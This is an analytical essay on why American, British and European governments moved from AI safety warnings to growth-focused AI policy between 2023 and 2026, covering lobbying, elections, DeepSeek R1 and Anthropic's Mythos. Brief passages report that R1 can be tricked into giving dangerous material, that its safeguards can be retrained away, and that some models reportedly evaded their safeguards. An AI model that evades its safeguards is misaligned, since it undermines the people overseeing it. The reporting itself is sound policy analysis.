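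The study carefully describes how these people write, but it is weak evidence about the period from 2023 to 2025. It does not include both a 2023 text and a 2025 text for any of the seven. The earlier text dates from 2017 for Khosla, 2020 for Pichai and July 2024 for Altman, whose two texts are two months apart. Pérez-Urbina left out speeches and testimony unless the speakers had published them as articles or posts, so the study omits Altman's two Senate appearances, which show the clearest reversal in OpenAI's record.

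Amodei's two texts also come from different occasions. The first is his speech at Bletchley on Anthropic's safety policy, and the second is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI might do, so the essay's higher score is unsurprising. His statement on the Paris summit, four months after the essay, shows that he was still worried about AI's risks.

Pérez-Urbina alone judged each sentence and chose the weights used in the scoring. Some of his choices are debatable. For example, an author who admits a risk scores a point against the doctrine, but one who acknowledges a critic's concern scores a point for it. He presents the scores as a guide to closer reading, not as an objective measure of belief. They also do not measure what an author wants from government, since a writer could be very enthusiastic about technology and still ask for strict licensing. He did not test whether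 any official read these texts or changed course because of them.

He also points out that 18 of the 19 people had declined to sign the call for a six-month pause in early 2023, and takes this as a sign that they already disagreed with the emphasis on safety. But three of the 18, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the extinction-risk statement two months later, so they may have objected to the pause while still believing in the danger.

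### Public requests and private lobbying

Critics say the companies never wanted strict rules, despite claiming to in public. The best-known evidence appeared in June 2023, a month after Altman's first testimony, when TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials. OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system under the draft AI Act, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. TIME reported that Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to place the duties for high-risk systems on companies that applied AI rather than those that built general-purpose models.

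OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its comments, that the draft law had since changed a lot, and that it still supported the EU's aim of safe AI. The timing partly supports this defence. OpenAI wrote the paper in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, so the paper doesn't show that OpenAI was telling Europeans and Americans different things at the same time.

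OpenAI's private position in Europe can also be reconciled with its public support for licensing. It told Europeans privately that its current model should not face the strictest rules. Altman then told senators publicly that licensing was for future systems, and the company published its view that existing models carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies. Altman was also open about his dislike of the EU's AI Act. Eight days after his testimony, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

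Altman also met lawmakers privately in Washington. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* reports that he spoke to about 60 of them at a dinner the night before the 2023 hearing and impressed many. Quartz wrote that he left the city "largely unscathed—if not empowered". Lawmakers are likely to go easier on an executive who asks for rules, which gave him a reason to ask whether or not he expected to get them. But no published record of the dinner suggests that he asked for anything different there than at the hearing.

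The more consistent pattern is that OpenAI supported rules that were far off and resisted those close to passing. It favoured a new agency to oversee future models, but resisted the AI Act, which the EU was about to pass. In August 2024, California's legislature was about to approve SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it in a public letter and said that such rules should be federal. Nine months later, Altman told the Senate that he did not think America needed even federal standards from NIST.

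Meta and Google also opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for weaker enforcement, then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it, but Cruz told the 2025 hearing that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated".

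## Elections, international rivalry and weak growth as causes

Governments had reasons to change their language on AI apart from what OpenAI or Microsoft told them. Elections brought new leaders to power in Britain and the United States, a Chinese company nearly matched the best American models, and much of Europe was short of growth and money. But most of these events came too late to have started the change, and slow growth had been a problem for years before it.

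### When each government turned

The table lists, for each government, the first text after the Bletchley summit that clearly put opportunity first.

| Government | Text | Had office changed hands since Bletchley? | Latest outside shock before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy | Joint paper on the AI Act, November 2023 | No | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| South Korea | Seoul summit texts, May 2024 (a partial turn) | No | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 |
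| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan, 13 January 2025 | Yes, July 2024 | Trump's election, November 2024 |
| United States | Order on AI leadership, 23 January 2025 | Yes, 20 January 2025 | Release of R1, 20 January 2025 |
| European Commission | Competitiveness Compass, 29 January 2025 | No, same president | Market fall over R1, 27 January 2025 |
| Japan | Law promoting AI research and use, May 2025 | Yes, October 2024, within the same party | American tariffs, April 2025 |

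Choosing these texts takes some judgement. South Korea kept safety as one of three aims. Counting Biden's national security memorandum would move the American date back to October 2024. The Competitiveness Compass was an economic plan devoted mainly to simplifying rules, and it called for the EU to lead in AI, according to Social Europe's *China's DeepSeek Is Changing the AI Race*. But von der Leyen had asked for the report behind it in September 2023, in the speech where she also warned of extinction from AI.

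France, Germany and Italy shifted fourteen months before Britain, under the same leaders who had been in office during the Bletchley summit. Britain, the United States and the Commission then published their texts within about two weeks of one another. The timing was mostly coincidence rather than a reaction to a common shock. Matt Clifford had been working on the British plan since July 2024, Trump's timetable was set by his inauguration, and the Commission was following up Mario Draghi's report of September 2024.

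### Trump's election and the pressure on other governments

Trump's victory explains the timing and direction of the change in American policy. AI was one target of a much wider campaign against regulation, which Velliet (2026) describes in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*. Trump ordered officials to repeal ten regulations for every new one, and his administration cut rules in telecommunications, energy, banking and healthcare. The White House counted 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in his first year, although Velliet warns that these figures are hard to verify. Given this programme, Trump would probably have cancelled Biden's reporting duty even if AI had made little progress since 2023.

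It is harder to show that Trump's election changed policy in other countries. In August 2025, Kraus made the fullest case that it did, naming four causes of the wider retreat from AI safety and ranking the Trump administration's influence first. The other three are geopolitical competition, pressure from industry, and AI's record of success.

Part of his argument is that international work on safety lost its sponsor. Biden's officials had introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers drew heavily on the voluntary commitments they had obtained from American companies. According to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), Britain and the EU had generally been Biden's allies on these questions and had shared his risk-based approach to regulation. When the US government lost interest, they lost their most powerful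 partner, which could have weakened their efforts even without any threat from Trump.

Kraus also describes American threats. Days after his inauguration, Trump called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation". In February 2025 he signed an order outlining plans for tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or other measures harmed American companies. His administration later lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act. European leaders were also worried about American military support for Ukraine and tariffs on their exports, so they had little reason to add a dispute over AI.

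This is good evidence that Washington applied pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure worked. Most of Kraus's examples are American actions, and he cites no foreign official who admitted yielding to pressure. The tariff order is dated 21 February, ten days after the Paris summit, so it cannot have influenced what governments said there. They could already have feared tariffs, though, because Trump had promised them throughout his campaign, and that fear could have influenced what they said.

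Kraus himself says that Trump's election cannot explain France's shift. The French government had reversed its position on general-purpose models and begun to question the AI Liability Directive before Americans voted. Kraus instead attributes the shift to the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT, Macron's long support for start-ups, and Mistral.

Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who attended the Paris summit, attributed its new direction to French ambition, the movement for open models, and DeepSeek. His account for Stanford HAI did not list Trump as a cause. Reich and Kraus disagree partly because Reich was explaining a summit that France had planned for most of a year, while Kraus began with the G7 statement of June 2025, which American officials helped to negotiate. Trump's influence is a much more plausible explanation for the G7 statement than for the summit. Pérez-Urbina mentions technological,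 commercial and political forces without ranking them.

Britain is the best test of the claim about tariffs, since the press attributed both its refusal to sign the Paris statement and the delay of its AI bill to a wish to please Washington. Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke, writing for Queen Mary University of London, call this a convenient story. They point out that the Action Plan already described light regulation as a strength that could give Britain an advantage over stricter places. The government also seemed hesitant almost four months before Trump's election, when it dropped a planned AI bill from the King's Speech of July 2024 at the last minute without giving a reason, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*.

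Critch and Luke explain the Action Plan better than they explain the delay to the bill, because ministers became evasive about it only after Trump took office. A government that already wanted light rules may have needed little persuasion to postpone the one strict rule it had promised.

American pressure is also a doubtful explanation for the Commission's withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have contributed but argues that the proposal was already in trouble. European governments have always struggled to agree on common rules for compensating injured people, and this draft left basic matters, such as what counts as fault, to national law. Some members of the European Parliament considered the directive unnecessary.

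American pressure increased later. Velliet lists embassy investigations, threats of export controls and, in December 2025, a ban on entry to the United States for Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen digital policy. These measures came after the change in European language and cannot have caused it. They may also have backfired, since *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) concludes that the Trump administration's hostility sped up the EU's attempt to end its dependence on American and Chinese technology. A European government that resented Trump therefore had as much reason to fund its own AI industry as one that wanted to please him.

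The change in Washington is consistent with the G7 statement and the delay of the British bill, but it cannot explain France's shift in 2023 or the Seoul summit in May 2024, which came before it. Outside the United States, it explains some of the strength of the shift, and perhaps why governments did not return to warnings, but not why the shift began.

### What DeepSeek's R1 changed

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025 and announced that it performed as well as o1, OpenAI's model for problems that require many steps of reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *DeepSeek-R1*. They had an existing model attempt mathematics and programming problems 16 times each, checked the answers by computer, and adjusted the model to make attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely. This required no worked solutions written by people. On problems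 from an American mathematics competition, an early version trained only in this way improved from 15.6 percent correct to 77.9 percent, above the average human competitor. The finished R1, which also learned from some human-style examples, scored 79.8 percent.

Customers noticed DeepSeek's low price. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of o1's output, about 27 times as much as DeepSeek's $2.19, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. DeepSeek also published the model and its method, so other companies could use both. It did all this under American export controls meant to keep the best chips out of China. Bômont and Rühlig (2025), writing for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, argue that the controls pushed the company to become more efficient because it had to make up for a shortage of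 computing power.

On 27 January, a week after R1's release, American stocks lost about $1 trillion in value and Nvidia alone lost about $600 billion, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*. Many investors had assumed that better AI would always need more and better chips. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but he also welcomed the idea that companies might build good models without spending billions. Meyer (2025) judges that Trump's administration appeared to have been as surprised as the investors.

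R1 came too late to have started the change in any of the main cases. France had named its summit eight months earlier. A week before the release, Keir Starmer promised to "win the global race" (Fortune, 2025). Trump signed his order on AI leadership and presented the $500 billion Stargate project before the markets fell.

R1 did strengthen the competitive argument at the Paris summit two weeks later. Macron said there that Europe would simplify its rules because it had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab. By then, a Chinese company had caught up quickly and the American government had dropped Biden's order. Either could explain his remark, though he had wanted looser rules since 2023.

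R1 could equally have supported an argument for safety. Guo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick it into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its safeguards. A few weeks after R1 appeared, Peter Kyle told Britain's institute to examine open models. Bômont and Rühlig thought the EU should use the moment to enforce strict security and ethical standards as well as to support European models. Reich argued that the success of a small outsider had destroyed the claim that safety rules merely protect large companies. Most politicians used R1 to support the policy they already had, so it explains some of the urgency of early 2025 but not the direction of policy.

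### Fear of China and fear of dependence

Politicians in Washington and Paris both spoke of a race. American officials feared that China would overtake them, while many Europeans worried more about relying on American companies for a technology that their economies would soon need. From Europe, America's lead can look like the problem even if China never catches up. Kraus cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else.

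This explains why DeepSeek's model alarmed Americans but encouraged Europeans. Semafor's *European AI firms encouraged by DeepSeek in scramble to catch up* found European technology leaders hopeful that they, too, could compete without American budgets. A French official who helped organise the Paris summit said that some companies wanted people to believe it was "game over", and that the news from China proved otherwise. The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap as the global AI race* (2025) reports that Macron and von der Leyen wanted to convey the same message.

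Fear of dependence fits France's behaviour much better than fear of China does. Macron had argued for years that Europe must not become a "vassal" of the United States, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers*. In 2021, according to the think tank CEPA, France led efforts that eventually restricted who could own certain data centres on its territory. Fear of dependence is also the only form of rivalry that helps explain the November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy asked for room for European companies to grow. But the fear was already several years old, so something else has to explain why it affected the AI Act only then. The obvious candidates are ChatGPT, which made general-purpose models commercially important, and the founding of Mistral.

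In the United States, rivalry with China explains what the two parties had in common. Biden and Trump both wanted faster permits for data centres and better access to electricity. In November 2024, under Biden, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that outperforms the best human minds. But rivalry cannot explain the decision that most clearly separated the two presidents. Both feared China, yet Biden kept the duty to report on dangerous models and Trump abolished it.

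The United States had the lead in AI and went furthest in rejecting the safety framing, while the EU was far behind and kept its binding rules for the most powerful models. A simple theory of rivalry would instead predict the most change where governments were furthest behind. Rivalry does explain why governments felt they had to hurry and why they chose the remedies they did, above all data centres, chips and national companies. It also helps to explain the turn away from strict rules, but only in continental Europe.

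### Weak growth and tight budgets

Starmer's government badly needed growth when it published the Action Plan. Energy Connects' *Starmer's 'Decade of Renewal' Is Already Running Behind Schedule* reports that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had only £10 billion to spare under her own budget rules, and that bond market movements twice threatened to wipe it out within little more than six months of Labour's victory. Ministers could not easily borrow or spend more, but AI could bring in private investment and make public services cheaper. AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* describes Labour's approach as a move from leading on safety abroad to saving money at home. In early 2026 a former Conservative cabinet minister told The Spectator Australia that plans to raise productivity in public services with AI were the last credible part of Labour's growth plan.

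Labour treated other industries in much the same way. Critch and Luke report that it loosened planning rules, told regulators to do more for growth, and replaced the competition regulator's chair, whom ministers considered too obstructive. Anything specific to AI, including its developers' arguments, is therefore less likely to have been the main reason for Labour's lighter approach. In Brussels, Draghi's report had also presented AI as a remedy for weak productivity.

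Weak growth is therefore a good explanation for the direction Britain and the EU took. When fear of catastrophe faded, officials turned to productivity because their economies lacked it. They could have turned to discrimination or workers' rights, as many critics of the Bletchley summit had wanted.

Weak growth does not explain the timing well. British productivity had been disappointing since the 2008 financial crisis, and Theresa May's government had already presented AI as a source of national renewal in its 2017 industrial strategy. The economy was also weak when Sunak held his safety summit. Budget pressure changed more quickly than productivity, but the worst of the bond trouble came in January 2025, months after Kyle had commissioned the Action Plan. The bond trouble may have made ministers more reluctant to upset investors with an AI bill in the following weeks, though there is no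 direct evidence of this.

Weak growth does not explain the shift in the United States, whose economy had grown faster than Europe's for years. A better explanation is that politicians like large investments. An administration official told Semafor (*Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*) that Trump became more interested in AI when he saw how much money was involved. A large car company might promise to invest $5 billion or $10 billion, while the big AI companies could raise and spend many times that. Some people in the administration later credited AI with almost all of the country's growth, but the policy was already in place by then, so this belief may have helped sustain it but could not have started it.

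A government can pursue growth without weakening its rules. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told The Irish Times that the lack of a single European capital market was a bigger problem for companies than regulation. Weak growth explains the billions that European leaders announced in Paris better than it explains their promises to cut red tape.

### Experience with AI

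By early 2025 people had been using ChatGPT for more than two years, and the disasters that Sunak described had not happened. Kraus argues that the world "woke up" to AI in early 2023. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, 58 percent of American adults had heard of it, and some people found the pace of progress frightening. On this view, part of the alarm was surprise, which faded as the technology became familiar.

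Governments may normally be optimistic about new technology, in which case the warnings of 2023 need much more explanation than their disappearance. Kraus's history of G7 statements gives this idea some support. The group's members were enthusiastic about AI from 2016 to 2018, cautious in 2023, and enthusiastic again in 2025, which he calls a full circle. Britain followed a similar path, from May's industrial strategy to the Bletchley summit and back to the Action Plan. But the return was not complete, because the G7 leaders' 2025 statement was more one-sided than their 2018 statement, which had asked industry to deal with safety, bias and misuse.

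Useful products gave officials a reason to be enthusiastic about AI. By mid-2025 OpenAI was reporting annual revenue of more than $10 billion, and researchers had found that AI made some workers noticeably more productive. Ukraine had shown the military value of AI-assisted drones. Ministers who wanted to promise shorter waiting lists or faster paperwork could point to existing tools more easily than in early 2023.

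The polling gives this explanation limited support. Kraus cites Ipsos surveys in which optimism about the net benefits of AI products rose between 2022 and 2024 by 10 percentage points in France and Germany, but by only 4 in the United States, whose government changed most. Comparing 2022 with 2024 also cannot show whether alarm peaked in 2023 and then declined, as this explanation requires. American voters did not become as relaxed about AI as their government, so Trump was evidently not following public opinion. In December 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that polls consistently found deep concern about AI, especially among young people and those worried about their jobs.

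If governments had changed course because experience reassured them, they should have done so at about the same time, but their changes were spread over a year and a half. France helped to write the paper against strict rules less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, too early to have been reassured by two quiet years. The clearest official appeal to experience came from Anne Bouverot, who said before the Paris summit that there was no evidence that people might lose control of AI. But the commission she co-chaired had largely dismissed such dangers by March 2024, before most of that experience.

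## The companies' messages as a cause

Mistral appears to have helped turn the French government against strict AI rules in November 2023. If one small company could do that, larger ones might have changed how other governments talked about AI.

The argument that AI companies influenced governments has four steps. Officials relied on the companies for knowledge of frontier AI. The companies changed their message from danger to opportunity, and regular contact let them convey it to officials. Officials' language then changed in the same direction. The argument fails if officials reached the new view first, or could easily have reached it without the companies.

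### What officials needed developers for

Officials relied on developers. On 24 July 2024, less than three weeks after taking office, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for 25 minutes. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation drawing on freedom-of-information documents, found that Hassabis agreed to act as industry's "sense check" on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety". Labour had just promised a law that would bind companies like his. Asking him was reasonable, since he knew more about frontier AI than almost anyone in government, but it also gave him an early chance to object.

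The American government also needed the companies. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including unreleased ones, by May 2026, and that much of this work depends on the companies' cooperation.

But officials relied on developers just as heavily in 2023, when Sunak was quoting their warnings. This dependence made governments easier to influence, but it didn't determine what they came to believe. It also varied by subject. A minister needs a developer to learn what an unreleased model can do or how much electricity the next one will use, but he can learn from his finance ministry that productivity is weak and from a newspaper that China is a rival. Developers therefore had the most power over technical forecasts, which politicians used to support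 both the safety and the opportunity framings.

Only some developers changed their message. OpenAI and Microsoft first called for licensing and later opposed it, and Google became more critical of regulation. Meta had always doubted the extreme risks, while Anthropic continued to warn about them.

### Who spoke first

The table sets the companies' statements beside three official decisions.

| Official decision | Developers' statements before it | Developers' statements after it |
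|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy oppose strict rules for general-purpose models, November 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft ask for licences; Mistral's adviser helps organise a letter against the AI Act | Altman puts national advantage first, July 2024 |
| Britain commissions the AI Opportunities Action Plan, early July 2024 | Sixteen companies make safety promises at Seoul | Altman's article, later that month; OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, January 2025 |
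| Trump's order on AI leadership, January 2025 | Altman's article; the Economic Blueprint, ten days before the order | OpenAI and Google advise the White House, March; Altman and Microsoft's president reject prior approval, May |

France fits the argument best, because Mistral lobbied before the government decided, and ministers then moved in the company's favour. But Mistral had not changed its message. It opposed strict rules from the start, while the best-known American developers were asking for oversight. The French case is good evidence that a national company can influence its own government, but no evidence that governments followed a change of mind across the industry.

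The timing of events in Britain does not fit the argument that the companies' messages caused the shift from safety to opportunity. Kyle commissioned the Action Plan before Altman published his article about democratic and authoritarian AI. OpenAI's Economic Blueprint came out on the same day as the finished plan, so neither could have been the model for the other.

In the United States, Altman's article came before Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which resembled it. Altman and Biden both wanted more data centres built and AI companies' secrets better protected, and OpenAI may well have contributed to the memorandum. But Chuck Schumer had spoken of American "dominance" two months before Altman's article appeared, so Altman may simply have been saying what many people in Washington already believed.

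The companies' sharpest reversals came too late to have caused the policy changes of early 2025. Altman rejected requiring government approval before AI models are released three months after Vance's speech in Paris. OpenAI's advice to the White House in March opened by quoting Trump's January order, so in that case the company was borrowing from the president.

Companies have good reasons to follow governments. They want contracts, permits and export licences from whoever is in office, and they are more likely to get a hearing if they repeat a president's language. Others made a similar shift when Trump moved back towards safety in 2026. Soon after he signed an order on testing frontier models, a political spending group that backs the AI industry began to endorse regulation, according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*. Ted Cruz, who had warned against heavy-handed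 rules a year earlier, urged Congress to "address catastrophic risk".

Governments and AI companies may have arrived at the same message independently, the companies because they needed power stations and the governments because they needed investment. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 gave both another reason to talk about speed.

### What the meeting records show

Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings, so it has the best public record of contact. The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (2025) used these lists to count 28 meetings between Kyle and people representing or advocating for technology companies from July to December 2024. He met them nearly 70 percent more often than his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan, had. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted only Kyle's meetings with seven American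 companies and found that these rose in early 2025. Democracy for Sale's total is much larger because it includes other ministers and senior civil servants.

| Count | Period | Whose meetings, and with whom | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | July to December 2024 | Kyle, with people representing or advocating for technology companies | 28 |
| Tech.eu | October to December 2024 | Kyle, with Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia | 10 |
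| Tech.eu | January to March 2025 | The same | 15 |
| Democracy for Sale | July to December 2024 | Ministers and senior officials, with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft; ministers, with two lobby groups | 161 |

The largest number is the least useful here because it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and because many of the companies' dealings with government concern cloud computing, online safety or tax. The Guardian's figure of 28 meetings also includes five in early August about online disinformation and that summer's riots. Almost all the others had "investment" or "opportunities" among their stated purposes, though Kyle also met Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others that August to discuss AI regulation.

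Kyle did not dispute the Guardian's count. "To this crime, I plead guilty," he said in *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London* (2025), and argued that meeting technology companies was his job. He said that 28 meetings in six months came to about two a week, but it is about one. He was there to announce an agreement with Google, and described the government as "a huge client" of the company. Many of his meetings were presumably between a customer and a supplier, or between a minister and a possible investor.

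Meetings show that a company had the chance to make its case, but not that it changed the minister's mind. The cause may run the other way, since a minister who has already chosen growth will invite more investors. The dates do not settle the question. In its answer to an information request, Kyle's department, DSIT (2025), lists meetings with Amazon and Meta on 9 July 2024, the same week that he commissioned the Action Plan. He had also visited Amazon's headquarters in Seattle while in opposition. But Labour was promising binding rules for developers throughout that period, so contact with the industry had not yet led the party to drop them.

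The official record is also thin. DSIT's (2025) list for July to September 2025 gives only the minister, date, organisation and a short statement of purpose. Some meetings never appeared on such lists. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* reports that Varun Chandra, a business aide in Downing Street, met executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. They discussed AI, changes to regulation and Trump's second administration. Any count from the published lists is therefore too low, and the missing meetings may be more important than the listed ones.

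Occasionally a document records what a minister said. Democracy for Sale found that in September 2024 Kyle told Amazon executives he was the "sector's champion" and "would advocate" for the company with Britain's competition regulator. This concerned competition law, not the safety of frontier models, but it shows how Kyle saw his job two months after taking office. A minister with that view would not have been eager to pass a law that developers disliked.

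Which groups were left out may matter more than how often the companies took part. Gina Neff, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told Democracy for Sale that many people in civil society found it harder to talk to Labour about technology than to the previous government. Smaller companies also complained about access. UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, told the Guardian that a handful of global companies could influence Downing Street directly while thousands of others went unheard. Just Security's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* criticised the government for adopting Clifford's plan without consulting a wider group. Clifford held shares in dozens of AI companies. If ministers hear mainly from companies and investors, they will hear a lot about investment, even if nobody lobbies them against safety rules.

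### Words that officials and companies shared

Just Security also argues that ministers sounded like the technology industry. Kyle warned that "the U.K. risks falling behind" and complained that "blockers" had controlled public debate for too long. Launching the Action Plan, Starmer said that fear of a small risk often makes people miss a massive opportunity. He urged public servants to take risks "as our brilliant entrepreneurs do". The article compares this language with *The Defence Reformation* by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence company Palantir. Sankar treats caution as an obstacle and writes that "the only requirement is winning".

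The resemblance is real, and Starmer's praise of entrepreneurs shows whom he admired, but the resemblance is poor evidence that frontier developers supplied the words. Palantir is not a frontier developer. "Falling behind" is so common a phrase that a parliamentary committee used it about military AI only days before the plan came out. Donelan had talked of an "AI superpower" in 2023, when OpenAI was calling for AI developers to be licensed. To show that officials borrowed from the companies, one would need an unusual term that a company used first and officials then repeated.

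Clifford's estimate of what AI could add to the British economy came from a report on Google. This is a documented case of a company's claim entering a government plan, and the claim concerns the size of the opportunity, as one would expect if the companies' messages had influenced policy. But Clifford had been commissioned to write about opportunities before he needed the number.

### Why Anthropic's warnings had less effect

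Anthropic met Kyle four times in the first three months of 2025, by Tech.eu's count, as often as Google and twice as often as OpenAI. In those months Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the Paris summit for neglecting the dangers of AI, while British ministers became vague about their AI bill. If meetings determined what ministers thought, Kyle should have been growing more worried about those dangers.

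Anthropic offered tools for public services and warned about both China and AI itself, which made it easy for officials to accept only part of its message. Trump's officials could agree with Amodei that democracies should keep their lead in AI while ignoring his fear of systems that act on their own.

Anthropic also had enemies in Washington. Goldman thinks its hiring of several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, may have soured its relations with Trump's technology advisers. In a 2026 post quoted in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, David Sacks, who had helped write Trump's action plan, suggested that Anthropic might be the AI industry's "boy who cried wolf".

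Officials seem to have chosen among the companies' messages. In 2023 Sunak listened to the developers who warned of extinction, although Meta disagreed with them. In 2025 Starmer and Trump preferred those who talked about growth and national advantage, although Anthropic was still warning of the risks. In either year, a politician could find a leading developer to support almost any policy short of a ban, so the companies' messages alone cannot explain the choice. They could make a choice easier to defend, since a minister who delays a law can point to respected experts who think the law would do harm.

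### Washington after Mythos

In 2026 the Trump administration partly reversed itself without an intervening election. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company thought this ability made the model too dangerous for general release and restricted it to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency.

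Officials reacted quickly. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting with the heads of financial companies. On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei. JD Vance, who had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris the year before, told the heads of the largest AI companies on a call that such models could be used against small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. "We all need to work together on this," he said, according to *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. In May Trump's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said that future models should be released only after they had been proved safe, "just like an FDA drug". Altman had called this sort of prior approval disastrous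 a year earlier.

The order officials drafted was much milder than that. It would have set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 90 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out compulsory licences (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of the companies' leaders, but he cancelled about three hours before the ceremony.

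Trump had spoken to Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI between the previous night and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He told reporters that the order might "get in the way" of America's lead over China. One source's explanation was that he "just hates regulation". The developers disagreed about the order, which OpenAI supported, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

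This is the most direct evidence of executives' influence in this history. A few named people spoke to the president, and within hours he dropped a policy that his officials had prepared. But he already disliked regulation, and Semafor's sources say these people succeeded partly because they had allies among White House staff.

Twelve days later Trump signed a version anyway, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme remains voluntary and covers only cyberattacks. The shorter period benefited the companies that had complained of delay, although no published account shows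 who asked for the change.

It is hard to separate the effect of Anthropic's message on the administration from that of the model, because the company announced the model and explained its danger at the same time. But Anthropic had been giving warnings for three years with little effect on Trump's officials. It was also poorly placed to persuade them by argument, since the Pentagon had recently declared it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

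Officials could also check Anthropic's claims. The NSA had access to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was "a step up over previous frontier models", particularly in simulated attacks that require many steps. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and it shortened this to 4.7 months the following February. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Since a rival soon had a model of similar ability, officials would have faced the problem within weeks even if Anthropic had said nothing.

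Transformer concludes that the models' capabilities mattered more than regulation opponents' access to the president. That is right about the direction of policy, but it underrates how much the opponents kept, because the signed order is voluntary and narrow, and the government still depends on developers to hand over their models. CSIS argues that developers, not the federal government, were setting the terms of the policy debate. They did so by deciding what to build and when to disclose it, which may be a greater power than lobbying.

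Mythos was one of several causes. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites one source who said that a plan for the Pentagon to test AI used by government was already in progress before the model appeared. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's supporters had asked Trump to make testing compulsory. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) also points to reports of models evading their safeguards and to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which made officials wary of depending on any company's terms. The quarrel explains a June memorandum on military contracts better than it explains the testing order.

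The administration went further in the autumn. On 9 October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which restored some of the compulsory reporting Trump had ended on his first day in office. The administration also withdrew a request that American developers not share unreleased models with the British institute, according to the Telegraph, as cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

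### Burnham and the AI Security Institute

Britain turned back towards safety under Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of senior MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. He read from a letter he had received the day before from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

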